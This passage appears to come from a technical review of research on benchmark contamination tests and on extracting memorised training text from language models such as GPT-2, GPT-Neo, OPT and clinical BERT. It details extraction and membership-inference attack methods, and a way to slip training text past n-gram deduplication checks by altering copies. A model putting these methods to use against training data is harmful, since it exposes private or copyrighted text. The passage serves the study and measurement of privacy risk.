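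The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would need an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into blocks of neighbouring items, called shards. For each shard, they subtract the average log-probability of its shuffled versions from that of the published order, and then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. Suppose there are 50 shards with an average difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 5. Then:

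t = 2 / (5/√50) ≈ 2.83

The p-value is about 0.003, smaller than the basic version could give with 99 shuffles.

To find out how many copies of a test set must be in the training data for the test to detect it, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's design on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly Wikipedia text. They added ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items each. The test missed all three sets included once (p-values from 0.156 to 0.478) and detected all seven included 10 or more times (p-values below one in ten billion). In a further experiment with one to seven copies, it began to detect some sets at two copies, and the team put the threshold for reliable detection at about four.

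A single copy was enough to raise some scores in the Hubble experiments, so a benchmark can affect scores without the order test detecting it. The test also could not have detected the questions that Bordt and colleagues planted, however many copies they used, because they scattered the questions at random instead of keeping them in the order of a file.

### What the order test found for GPT-2

Oren and colleagues applied the test to the largest GPT-2 model and found no significant result on seven benchmarks. Six of these came out between 2018 and 2021, after the last links in WebText, so GPT-2 could hardly have learned from their files. For those six, the results mainly confirm that the test does not produce false positives.

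Only LAMBADA, from 2016, was early enough to be included in WebText. Its p-value was 0.084, the lowest of the seven but above the usual 0.05 threshold. OpenAI's search had also found little overlap between LAMBADA and WebText, but neither method rules out that WebText contained a single copy of the file.

The test would not help with LAMBADA and OPT. OPT was trained on the passages in the original novels, not in the benchmark's order, so the test could give a high p-value even if OPT had seen every passage.

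The guarantee against false alarms also holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If a file groups its questions by subject, each question helps to predict the next, and a model not trained on the file will still assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. Numbered items and neighbouring duplicates can cause the same problem. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU had this problem. As a control, they ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers. They recommend that benchmark designers shuffle their items before publication and say so.

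Fu and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for coding and reasoning tasks, though they did not test it. Repeated testing also raises the risk of false positives. The lowest p-value in the audit for a single benchmark file was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. With five models and seven such benchmarks, a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.0014, so this result is borderline. The shard version also gives exact p-values only in the limit of many samples, and it assumes that the items are independent.

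### Adding another example from the dataset

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose CoDeC, which detects contamination from how context changes a model's predictions. A model usually predicts a text better after seeing an example of the same kind. For instance, one maths problem shows it how the next is likely to be phrased. If the model has already learned the dataset's style, the example adds little and may interfere with patterns it has memorised.

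For each text x, CoDeC computes the average log-probability per token twice, once for x alone and once for x after another text from the dataset:

Δ(x) = (average log-probability after the other text) − (average log-probability alone)

The dataset's score is the percentage of texts for which Δ is negative. For example, if a text's average log-probability falls from −2.0 to −2.1, Δ is −0.1 and the text counts towards the score. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a strong sign of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence of it, and scores in between as ambiguous.

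In a test on 13 models with known training data, including Pythia, CoDeC separated datasets in the training text from other datasets almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. On the same comparison, the AUC was 0.757 for loss, 0.785 for Min-K% and 0.896 for the zlib score. These AUCs measure how well each method classifies whole datasets, so they are not comparable with the MIMIR figures, which are for individual texts.

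The choice of datasets makes the result hard to interpret. Pythia's training datasets were parts of the Pile, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the non-training datasets were benchmarks, news and other material published later. The two groups therefore differ in date and often in kind, a problem that undermined earlier evaluations, and the paper reports no check with a blind classifier. The fine-tuning experiments give better evidence because the dataset stays the same. Scores rose above 90% after the team fine-tuned four models on datasets that included some the models had not seen before.

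Other results in the paper suggest that CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text rather than exposure to particular texts. When the team fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the CoDeC score also became high for the MMLU questions left out. In OLMo 7B, scores for the training datasets had risen sharply by step 10,000, only about 2% of the way through training, and changed little afterwards. The model had probably not yet seen most of the sampled texts by that step.

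Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove membership. They present this as an advantage for judging benchmarks, since training on close imitations of a test can also make test scores misleading. But OpenWebText would be expected to score high for GPT-2 even on pages that were never in WebText. A dataset of very varied texts can also score up to 60% without being in the training data, while a thousand copies of one text score low even if the model was trained on it. With one model tuned heavily for chat, everything scored above 99%. The researchers therefore advise comparing several models on the same dataset, including one too old to have been trained on it.

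### Claims about one text and claims about a dataset

Loss, Min-K% and a single reference model are of little help in showing that GPT-2 was trained on a particular web page. LiRA could make the claim somewhat more or less likely, but its error rate is too high to support an accusation about one page. A low score also doesn't show whether the model was trained on the original page or a copy on another site.

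A claim about a whole benchmark is easier to support. A very low p-value in the order test is good evidence that the training text included the benchmark's file, if the examples in the file were in arbitrary order. A high p-value does not show that the benchmark was absent. A high CoDeC score supports only the broader claim that the model learned from the benchmark or from similar text.

Ordinary loss can also help show whether a model saw a whole dataset if the tester has held-out texts from the same source, because averaging over many texts makes small differences clearer. Meta's comparison of OPT on the public and hidden ConvAI2 conversations worked this way. Few benchmarks have a hidden set chosen at random from the same items. If the same designers wrote new questions later, a difference in loss might again be due to the questions' dates rather than to whether the model had seen them.

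None of these methods measures exploitation.

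## Recovering memorised text from trained models

Membership tests give only a score or a probability. If a model outputs a long, unusual passage word for word, that is much better evidence that the passage was in its training text, because chance would almost never produce it. But a model may fail to produce a passage it was trained on, and may even have stored the passage but need a different prompt to reproduce it.

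### Passages recovered from GPT-2

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2020) recovered hundreds of passages of WebText from GPT-2 without having the corpus. It generated a large amount of text with the biggest GPT-2 model, then used membership scores to pick out the samples most likely to be copies of training text.

They produced 200,000 samples of 256 tokens with each of three methods:

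- plain sampling, which starts from an empty prompt and draws each token from the 40 most probable ones
- sampling with a decaying temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities at first, so that the openings vary, and restores them over the first 20 tokens, so that the model can follow a memorised passage once it has started one
- sampling from web prompts, which starts from 5 to 10 tokens of a page in Common Crawl

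Perplexity alone did not reliably identify which samples were copies. In a first trial, most of the samples wrongly flagged as copies were repetitive text such as "I love you. I love you", and the real copies were mostly common text such as software licences. The team therefore added five other measures. Two compared the large model's perplexity with that of a smaller GPT-2 model, one compared it with the text's size after zlib compression, and one compared it with the perplexity of the same text in lower case. The last took the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens, to detect a copied passage surrounded by original text.

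Three methods and six measures give 18 combinations. For each combination, the team chose 100 of the 1,000 highest-ranked samples, skipping near-duplicates. The table shows how many of each 100 were memorised.

| Ranking measure | Plain sampling | Decaying temperature | Web prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Comparison with small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Comparison with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
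| Comparison with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowest perplexity in 50 tokens | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Comparison with lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

One of four researchers searched the web for each sample and marked it as memorised if a substantial part matched a page exactly. OpenAI then searched WebText for places where all the sample's 3-grams occurred close together. A matching web page may not have been in WebText, and 3-grams can occur near each other without forming the sample's text, but both errors are unlikely to affect the same sample. After removing repeats, the team had 604 memorised samples, a third of the 1,800 candidates.

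The largest group, with 109 passages, was news. There were also 79 log files and error reports, 54 licences and similar notices, 54 lists of things such as countries or games, 50 working web addresses, 35 random-looking strings and 31 pieces of computer code. Forty-six passages named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. (Some passages belong to more than one group.)

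The figure of 604 is a minimum, and probably a very low one, since the team inspected only 1,800 of its 600,000 samples. What a model reproduces also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-2 correctly continued π for 25 digits when given "3.14159", but for 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". It did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 passages found with web prompts when given the same short prompt again, but it did reliably reproduce nearly all of them when the prompt included all the text before the memorised part. The team also extended one piece of code into a complete file of 1,450 lines.

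GPT-2 memorised all this text even though its average loss was only about 10% lower on training pages than on unseen ones, so a small gap in average loss does not rule out memorisation.

### Counting documents or counting occurrences

A passage found on thousands of web pages, such as a standard licence, is a less worrying thing to memorise than one found on a single page. Carlini and colleagues therefore define a string as k-eidetic memorised if the model can be made to produce it and at most k training documents contain it:

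|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

Here X is the set of training documents and s is the string. The measure counts each document containing s once, however often s occurs in it. If one page repeated Ida Venn's telephone number 50 times and no other page included it, k would be 1.

A string memorised at k = 1 appeared in only one training document, but it may have appeared there many times. "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" lists nine random-looking strings that GPT-2 memorised, each from a single document in which it occurred between 10 and 311 times. GPT-2 also made about 12 passes over WebText, so it processed even the least repeated of these strings about 120 times.

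The team used a page on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, to estimate how many repetitions were needed for memorisation. The page listed links to Reddit threads, some of them many times. The team gave three GPT-2 models the links' shared opening, generated 10,000 continuations with each model, and looked for the exact links. If a link did not appear, they made the task easier by adding the thread's six-character identifier and searching more thoroughly for the most probable continuation.

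| Occurrences of the link | Largest model (1.5 billion parameters) | Medium model (345 million) | Smallest model (117 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | yes | yes | with the code |
| 113 | yes | yes | no |
| 76 | yes | with the code | no |
| 72 | yes | no | no |
| 64 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 (two links) | yes | with the code | no |
| 35 | yes | with the code | no |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
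| 17 (two links) | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no |

The largest model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. Over 12 training passes, 33 occurrences amount to about 400 exposures. The test covered only 13 similar links on one page, so 33 is not a general threshold. Ordinary prose may need fewer repetitions, because a model can predict much of it without having seen it but must store a random code in full. The effect of model size is clearer, since all three models learned from the same page.

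### Prompting GPT-Neo with its own training text

The GPT-2 study showed that memorisation happens but could not show how much of the corpus it affects. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) addressed this question using GPT-Neo, a family of next-token models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained these models on the Pile, so the researchers could take prompts directly from the training text.

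"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" defines a passage s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training text contains some k-token prompt p followed immediately by s, and the model produces exactly s when it is given p and always chooses the most probable next token. For example, if the Pile contained "The last keeper at Skerrow Point was Ida Venn", the name would be extractable if the model produced it when given "The last keeper at Skerrow Point was". In the experiments, s was always 50 tokens long, or about 127 characters, so a model is unlikely to reproduce most passages by chance.

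Few passages in the Pile occur hundreds of times, so a purely random sample would reveal little about repetition. The team therefore drew 1,000 passages from each of many bands of repetition, for each of several lengths. The rates for this sample are much higher than for the Pile as a whole, but they show how memorisation changes with three factors:

- Model size: a model with ten times as many parameters completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages.
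- Repetition: the share completed rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, from low rates for passages with only a few.
- Prompt length: the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

A model can sometimes complete a passage it has never seen, such as a list of consecutive numbers. To estimate how often this happened, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, and larger GPT-2 models did little better than smaller ones. General skill at predicting text therefore cannot explain most of GPT-Neo's results.

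GPT-2 is an imperfect comparison because WebText and the Pile share many web pages. Some of the 6% may be text that GPT-2 had memorised. If so, the difference between the two models slightly understates how much GPT-Neo had memorised.

Carlini and colleagues also tested a random sample of the Pile. With prompts of 950 tokens, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of passages, the smallest 4% and the largest GPT-2 model 2%. The researchers estimate from this sample that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the largest GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2.

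A test that accepts only one continuation misses some text copied from the training data. If a prompt occurs in two documents with different continuations, a model that reproduces the second document fails the test for the first. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% followed the same prompt somewhere in the Pile.

Someone without the training text would recover less. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted the largest GPT-Neo model with short, random pieces of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. The output contained 1,799 of the 5,010 passages that the model was known to complete when given the right prompt, just over a third. It also included 618 passages that the model had failed to complete in the prompting test, so neither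 method finds everything.

### Masked models

BERT does not continue a prompt, so this definition does not apply to it. Carlini and colleagues used a different definition for T5, a family of Google models trained to fill in missing stretches of text. They removed 15% of a passage's tokens and counted the passage as memorised if the model restored all of them. For a 200-token passage, the model must restore 30 tokens given the other 170.

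The 3-billion-parameter T5 model had memorised 3.5% of passages with 100 copies in its training text, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. Larger T5 models memorised more, as with GPT-Neo, but memorisation did not rise steadily with repetition. Passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to restore than those with 159 to 196, apparently because many of the less repeated passages were mostly blank space.

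The gap between 3.5% and 53.6% reflects differences in data and task as well as training method. T5 was trained on C4 and GPT-Neo on the Pile, and T5 had to restore scattered tokens while GPT-Neo had to write 50 in a row. Still, it is reasonable to expect BERT to reproduce less of its training text than a next-token model would after the same exposure, since each pass trains it to predict only about one token in seven. However, BERT's exposure to its novels was unusually high, so the T5 result does not rule out that BERT memorised parts of them.

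### The effect of removing repeated text

If repetition drives memorisation, removing duplicates should reduce it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) tested two ways to remove them in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. One uses MinHash to find near-duplicate documents, much as Meta did for OPT. The other finds any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once and removes the extra copies, even if the surrounding documents differ.

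A program can find repeated runs of text with a suffix array, a sorted list of every ending of a text. The endings of "banana" in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Endings that begin with the same letters are next to each other, so the program can find the repeated "ana" by comparing neighbours. In a corpus, it looks for neighbours that share their first 50 tokens.

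| Dataset | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated runs of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word (news sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

Some duplicates had already been removed from C4 and RealNews, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times in C4. When Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on C4, over 1% of the tokens it produced without a prompt belonged to memorised passages. Deduplicating the training data cut this share about tenfold without making the models worse at predicting text.

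Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, explain why the reduction is so large. They generated text with several models, including some trained on OpenWebText. A passage with ten copies in the training text appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the models had reproduced passages in proportion to their number of copies, it would have appeared ten times as often. Doubling the number of passes over the corpus roughly tripled how often a passage appeared in the output, whatever its number of copies.

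They also generated a million samples with each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4. The model trained on text without repeated runs produced about one-twentieth as many distinct 400-character passages from its training data as the other model did.

Kandpal and colleagues tried three of the membership scores from the GPT-2 study on text that a model had generated. The best AUC was 0.90 for passages with many copies in the training text, but all three scores were close to chance for passages with a single copy. The GPT-2 study had probably found mainly repeated text, because GPT-2 rarely generates anything else from WebText. The effect of repetition helps explain why membership scores identified hundreds of passages for GPT-2 but did little better than guessing on the Pile.

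In the GPT-Neo study, Carlini and colleagues also tested the C4 models with prompts. Removing repeated runs of text cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% among passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, but it did not help with passages that had occurred more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that slightly different copies of these more frequent passages had escaped removal, which is more likely when there are many copies.

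### Why OPT reproduced so little of the Pile

When Carlini and colleagues repeated the GPT-Neo test on OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, larger models again memorised more, but the rates were far lower than for GPT-Neo. Even the 66-billion-parameter model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. Without OPT's exact training corpus, the researchers could not tell whether this was because Meta had prepared its data more carefully, including by removing duplicates, or because OPT's mix of data was different.

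Deduplication is a plausible explanation because the test used many passages that occur often in the Pile. Meta's deduplication may have left only one or two copies of some of them, although it did not remove passages repeated across otherwise different documents.

OPT's different mix of training data probably matters too. Meta left out the Pile's computer code, for example, and code and software licences were prominent among the passages that every GPT-Neo model had memorised. If the prompts came from the whole Pile, many of them tested OPT on documents it was not trained on.

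To measure memorisation without prompts from the Pile, Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens with each model and counted those in 50-token runs that appeared word for word in large public text collections.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output copied | Different 50-token runs copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 0.135% | 165,628 |
| OPT | 1.3 | 0.031% | 38,941 |
| OPT | 6.7 | 0.094% | 108,787 |
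| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia, deduplicated Pile | 1.4 | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| Pythia, deduplicated Pile | 6.9 | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |

(The runs overlap, so a copied passage of 100 tokens can contain 51 of them. The last column is therefore not a count of separate passages.)

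OPT still copied less than GPT-Neo, but the gap was only about fivefold for the smaller models and just over twofold for the larger ones, compared with orders of magnitude in the prompting test. The prompting test measured how much of the training text a model could complete, while this one measured how much of its output was copied, but the smaller gap still suggests that the choice of prompts accounted for much of the original difference. The true gap may be even smaller, because text that OPT copied from sources missing from the public collections would not have been counted.

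The Pythia results do not fit the deduplication explanation well. The models trained on a deduplicated Pile copied slightly more than those trained on the ordinary version, whereas deduplicating C4 reduced copying tenfold. Removing duplicate documents may not be enough if different documents contain the same passages.

Nasr and colleagues suggest that OPT's rate is also low because Meta trained it on too little text for its size. However, only OPT models with more than 15 billion parameters fall below the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, and the two they tested had about 230 and 45. The number of passes over the corpus may be more relevant. OPT's training made fewer than two passes, while GPT-2's made about 12, and GPT-2 reproduced four times as much text as the OPT model of similar size.

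A better test would compare OPT with GPT-Neo only on passages that occur once and come from the eight parts of the Pile that Meta included. If OPT still memorised far less, the mix of data could not be the main reason.

### How much a model can store

The recovery experiments give minimum figures. A limit from the other direction comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, who estimate how much information a model can hold about its training text. They point out that reproducing a text does not prove memorisation, since a model that can add will complete a sum it has never seen. They therefore measure how much better the trained model predicts a text than a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

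memorised bits = log₂ [ max(p_model(x), p_reference(x)) / p_reference(x) ]

In the earlier sentence naming Ida Venn, GPT-2 assigned the two tokens of her name 5 and 20 times the probability that the reference model did, and it assigned every other token the same probability as the reference model. The whole sentence was therefore 5 × 20 = 100 times as probable under GPT-2 as under the reference model, which corresponds to log₂ 100, or about 6.6, memorised bits.

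To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models of GPT-2's design on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2¹¹), so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. As the team added more sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could store about 5,100 of these sequences. Increasing the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

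For the largest GPT-2 model, with about 1.556 billion parameters, the calculation is:

1.556 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 0.7 GB

WebText is 40 GB, so GPT-2 could have stored only a small part of it word for word. A capacity of 0.7 GB is 1.75% of WebText's file size, but the share of the text stored could be higher because ordinary prose contains much less information than its file size suggests. If WebText could be compressed to 8 GB, for example, 0.7 GB would be about 9% of it. But GPT-2 also has to use its parameters for grammar, facts and everything else it learned, which leaves less room for specific passages.

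The same calculation gives about 79 GB for the largest OPT model, compared with a corpus of 800 GB. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the random-text experiments, whose models had at most 20 million parameters.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also depends on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar experiment with random labels gave about 0.8 bits. These two estimates would put GPT-2's capacity at about 0.4 GB and 0.15 GB respectively.

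These estimates concern a model's total capacity, which is not divided evenly among documents, so they do not limit what it can store about any single passage. A random string of 50 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary carries only about 780 bits, so 0.7 GB could hold about 7 million such strings. A person's address needs far less space than one of these strings. The capacity estimate is a good argument against GPT-2 containing a copy of WebText, but it does not rule out the model having memorised someone's personal details from one of the pages.

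Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text after careful deduplication. With a large enough training set, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so general prediction could explain every successful completion. This is consistent with the GPT-Neo results, which came mainly from passages with several copies. A successful completion is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the passage is hard to predict or the researchers have a comparison model such as GPT-2.

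### Whole books

Averages across a corpus can also hide large differences between works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, the collection of published books in the Pile. They prompted each model with 50 tokens from a book, starting a new prompt about every ten characters, and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50 tokens.

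They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. Even a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% would produce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

The table shows how much of two books lay in passages that a model would reproduce with at least 1% or at least 50% probability.

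| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | The same book, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | The same book, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on both books. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the 200 books, including the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from its first few words.

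Commercial chat models can also reproduce training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering text from all four models tested. The most it recovered of one book ranged from 4% to 96%, depending on the model. Exact matching probably understates how much text models have memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports substantially more memorisation when copies with small differences also count.

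The Pythia result is the most relevant to OPT, because Pythia was trained on the Pile and its largest version still memorised very little of either book. OPT's novels came from BooksCorpus instead, and Meta removed duplicates and made fewer than two passes over the data. The books that the Llama models memorised most fully were often famous ones that are widely quoted and copied online. Few of the self-published novels in BooksCorpus were probably copied that widely, so OPT is unlikely to have memorised many of them in full. BERT is harder to judge, because its training made at least 40 passes over the same novels, but it has far fewer parameters and was trained to fill in missing words.

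## When recovered text is evidence of a privacy leak

A passage recovered from a model is evidence of a privacy leak only if the model learned it from a private source, rather than from public copies or a pattern that makes it easy to predict. The passage must also reveal something that its writer or subject did not mean to circulate in that way.

Much recovered text fails the first condition. In one experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model received the first 25 tokens of documents from its training text. It reproduced the next 25 tokens of many of them word for word, especially software licences and other standard notices. Suppose a private file about the Skerrow Point lighthouse ends with a common licence. A model could reproduce the licence without having been trained on the file, so counting the licence as recovered from the file would exaggerate the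 leak.

Searching the training text for a model's exact output can miss a leak. If a person's private telephone number appears on several pages in different formats, the search may find nothing, and the searcher might wrongly conclude that the model produced the number by chance.

### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, propose a way to separate common text from text learned from a single document. They define counterfactual memorisation as the change in a model's performance on a document x when the training text leaves x out:

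mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)], where S contains x and S′ does not

S and S′ are random subsets of a collection, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M is the model's accuracy on x, the share of tokens for which its most probable prediction is correct. E is the average over many subsets and training runs.

In this invented example, two models have each document in their training text and two do not:

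| Document | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page about Ida Venn | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30 |
| Copy of a common licence | 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01 |

All four models can recite most of the licence, but this copy of it made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so each document was in the training text of about 100 models and missing from about 300. In a collection of news articles, a notice written entirely in capitals scored 0.65 and a report about a suspended school student scored 0.28. Automatically generated notices about share options, which exist in many near-identical versions, scored about 0.036. Some very difficult documents also scored low, because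 the models could not learn them even when trained on them.

These scores show which kinds of text depend on a single document, but they are not estimates for BERT, GPT-2 or OPT. They come from models with about 112 million parameters that made 60 passes over their training text, many more passes than GPT-2 or OPT made. Only OpenAI could measure the same thing for GPT-2, because it would mean retraining the model many times on parts of WebText.

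A model can also leak private information from a page with a low score. Suppose a 500-token page contains a ten-token telephone number. If a model gets every token of the number wrong before training on the page and every token right afterwards, its accuracy on the page rises by only 10/500, or 0.02. If the number appears on 20 pages, leaving one of them out of training may not change the accuracy at all, even though the model can reproduce the number.

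### Completing passages removed from the training text

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still complete a passage when every exact copy is missing from its training text. They trained models of GPT-2's design, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 152,000 of these 50-token passages. The team then deleted those passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch.

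The new model still completed about 40% of them. Liu and colleagues chose a few of these passages at random, searched the original corpus for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one. Several of the passages came from pages built on a template. One site, for example, has a page for each surname, with the same questions about its origin and coat of arms. If the page for one surname were deleted, a model could presumably take the name from the prompt and the rest from the other pages.

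After a stricter deletion that removed any text sharing as few as five consecutive tokens with the listed passages, the retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages. Most of the passages it completed were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

In this study, a passage is a member if it shares at least one n-gram with the training text. The results show that no value of n distinguishes between text a model could have learned from and text it could not. With n set to 50, the definition misses near-duplicates from which a model can learn to reproduce the passage. With n set to 5, it includes much unrelated text, and deleting all the matches removed about 31% of the corpus, compared with 0.05% for exact copies.

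Someone could exploit this to evade an n-gram check. Liu and colleagues took recent texts, such as a news article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a 500-million-parameter model could complete the original text word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked well, while cutting the text into short chunks mostly failed.

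Deleting one page and retraining may therefore not stop a model from reproducing what the page contained. But the study gives no reason to think that models invent personal details that turn out to be correct, because it found no completion that went beyond nearby text or a recognisable pattern. A long, unusual passage in a model's output is still strong evidence that the information was somewhere in the training text, but weaker evidence of which document it came from.

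### BERT models trained on hospital notes

A failed extraction, on the other hand, does not show that a model has stored nothing. Two studies of the same BERT models reached very different results because they tested different things.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, continued BERT's training on 1.2 million notes about 27,906 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The database contains no real names, so they gave the patients invented ones. They tried to recover a named patient's conditions from the model. In the simplest test, they gave the model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___" and ranked the possible conditions by how well they filled the gap.

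For conditions taken from diagnosis codes, the smaller model had an AUC of 0.614, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking conditions by how common they were, without using the patient's name, gave an AUC of 0.926. The notes may have made the task unusually hard, since only 0.3% of sentences mentioned a patient's surname. Lehman and colleagues therefore trained another version on artificial sentences that each linked a name to a condition. On a second list of conditions, extracted from the notes themselves, this version reached 0.784, below the 0.933 for ranking by frequency.

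They also generated 500,000 samples of text from each of three models. Among the generated sentences that named a patient, the share that also gave one of that patient's true conditions was:

- 23.5% for the model trained on the notes
- 4.2% for a version with a patient's name added to every sentence of the notes
- 12.2% for the original BERT, which had no access to the notes

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites the figure of about 4% as an example of extraction. Such a figure means little without a comparison, as the result for the original BERT shows. Patients had about 30 recorded conditions on average, so a model could often be right by naming a common one. The difference between 23.5% and 12.2% might reflect memorised facts about patients or general knowledge of which conditions are common in intensive care.

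Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, asked instead whether a given piece of a note had been in the training text. BERT does not assign a probability to a whole text, so they hid 15% of the tokens at random and added up the negative log-probabilities of the hidden ones. They averaged this over ten random choices to get a score E. They then subtracted the score from a reference model, a version of BERT trained on biomedical publications:

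L(s) = E(s; hospital model) − E(s; reference model)

This is the reference score adapted to a masked model, so a low value again suggests that s was in the training text. For the smaller hospital model, the results were:

| Measure | Hospital model's score alone | With the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, pieces of 20 to 60 tokens | 0.662 | 0.900 |
| AUC, pieces of 10 to 20 tokens | 0.516 | 0.830 |
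| AUC, all of a patient's pieces combined | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Members found at 10% false positives | 15.6% | 79.2% |
| Members found at 1% false positives | 1.1% | 60.4% |

(The last two rows are for the longer pieces.)

These AUCs are far higher than those for next-token models on MIMIR, the benchmark built from the Pile. The hospital collection was much smaller, and the attackers had a reference model trained on similar text. But the non-members came from only 89 patients, and testing a classifier given only the notes, without either model, would be a useful check for differences between the groups. The groups differed in an obvious way in the test where the AUC rose to 0.960. The model had been trained with a name in front of every sentence, and only the members in the test had names attached, so a program could have separated many members from non-members just by looking for a name.

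The two studies are consistent. The attackers in the second already had the text of the note and wanted to know whether the model had trained on it, which is much easier than recovering an unknown diagnosis. Confirming that a note was in the training data can still be harmful, because it reveals that someone was a patient in intensive care. Lehman and colleagues had warned that stronger attacks might succeed.

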